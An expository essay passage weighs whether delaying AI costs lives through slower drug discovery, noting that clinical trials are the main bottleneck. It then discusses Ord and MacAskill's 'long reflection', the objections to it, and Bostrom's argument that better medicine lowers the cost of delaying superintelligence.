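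Investors disagree about how much AI will change drug development. Bijan Salehizadeh told Primack and Rychlewski that the biggest costs are in phase 2 and 3 trials, and he fears that AI will help mainly with statistics and paperwork rather than recruiting patients at hundreds of hospitals. Robert Nelsen expects AI to transform the industry eventually, but says this will require more biological data as well as faster regulation. For most drugs, though, the trials are a larger obstacle than the FDA's review.

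A delay in AI can lead to deaths even when drug trials are long. If AI finds a drug six months late and the trials take as long as before, patients get the drug six months late. The exception is a drug that would have spent those six months waiting for a place in a trial anyway. Pearlman's toll booth analogy implies that drugs do queue for trials. If he is right, slowing AI would lead to fewer deaths than the usual multiplication suggests, and running more trials would save more lives.

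This record also lags behind the technology. Drugs now in late trials have spent years in earlier tests, so their designers used much weaker AI than companies have today. Santoro (2026) reports that the first sizeable group of AI-designed drugs is reaching phase 3 this year, so better evidence should come soon. Newer models might help companies choose better targets and so raise the success rate in phase 2, where there is the most to gain.

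Trials would probably remain the bottleneck for a while even if AI became very good at predicting a drug's effects. Regulators would want proof that the predictions were reliable, and the obvious way to get it is to compare them with trial results. Without that check, a promising measurement can mislead doctors, as CD4 counts did with AZT. If the predictions kept proving correct, regulators could safely make the trials smaller and shorter.

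### Delaying AI and delaying irreversible choices

The harm from delay depends on what people postpone. If they postpone building or launching advanced AI, they also postpone any cures it would bring. The philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill have proposed a different kind of delay, called the "long reflection". Humanity would already have advanced technology, but would put off irreversible choices, such as settling other star systems or fixing permanent institutions, until people had worked out what kind of future they wanted.

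MacAskill argues that people have often been confidently wrong about morality. Aristotle thought hard about ethics and still defended slavery, and MacAskill expects people today are making mistakes just as bad. A civilisation that spread to the stars too soon might make such mistakes permanent. *Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020) collects interviews in which MacAskill imagines perhaps 10 billion people debating these questions for 10,000 years, or even a million. Ord thinks centuries might be enough. *For A Deep Reflection* quotes his 2020 book *The Precipice*, where he describes this period of debate as a chance to "reflect upon what we truly desire" once humanity is safe from extinction.

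Medicine could keep improving throughout the long reflection. MacAskill says that the reflection would begin with "far greater technological power than we have now", and that people might already have solved problems such as poverty. He now treats it as one version of a broader idea, a society that is on course for a very good future without having settled what that future is. Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), which sets out his idea, lists scientific knowledge and material abundance among the things such a society would want whatever its final aims. Curing cancer or malaria does not commit humanity to a particular future, so cures would not have to wait until the reflection ended. Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day therefore does not measure how many people would die because of the long reflection.

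At present death rates, nearly everyone alive today would die during a wait of a century. If medicine had already reduced everyone's risk of death to that of a healthy 20-year-old, only about 7 per cent would die in that time. Even those deaths would count against the long reflection only if the postponed choice would have prevented them, and settling other stars seems unlikely to do that. The main losers would be people who might otherwise have been born there. MacAskill thinks the delay is tiny compared with the time available. Life on Earth alone may have 500 million years left, and a delay of 10,000 years would take up 0.002 per cent of that.

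It may be hard to postpone the irreversible choices without also postponing advanced AI. The long reflection is supposed to start after humanity has survived the arrival of advanced AI, so it provides no protection during that arrival. Anyone who thinks the arrival is too dangerous has to delay AI and accept the loss of its cures. In *Viatopia*, MacAskill asks whether people should speed up AI to cure disease or slow down to gain wisdom and security, but he does not answer.

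Making the world safe enough for a long reflection might also require the choices that the reflection was meant to postpone. *Long reflection*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, records the objection that removing nearly all risk of extinction would almost certainly take large, irreversible decisions about, for example, global governance. A world authority strong enough to stop anyone from building a dangerous AI might be impossible to remove later. People would then have committed to their most important institution before they had finished thinking about it. Medicine can create a similar problem, since a cure for ageing could keep a dictator in power for centuries.

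Lukas Gloor, whom MichaelA also quotes, doubts that a long reflection would deal with the worst dangers. He argues that most bad futures would come from irreversible accidents, and far fewer from choices people made after years of careful thought. A society capable of a long reflection would already have avoided most of those accidents. A reflection could also go on too long. Bostrom notes that if the people in charge are always young and healthy enough to prefer waiting, each generation may find reasons to postpone launching superintelligence. The same could happen with settling space.

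Better medicine would also reduce the number of lives lost by delaying superintelligence. In Bostrom's example, people become confident that age-related decline will fall by 90 per cent within five years. Waiting 50 years for superintelligence would then carry about the same risk of death as waiting less than ten years does now. He thinks specialised AI might achieve such a breakthrough without anyone fully deploying a more general system. Governments could therefore encourage medical AI while holding back the most dangerous systems. This would work only if medical AI can make that much progress without the same dangerous abilities, and nobody yet knows whether it can.
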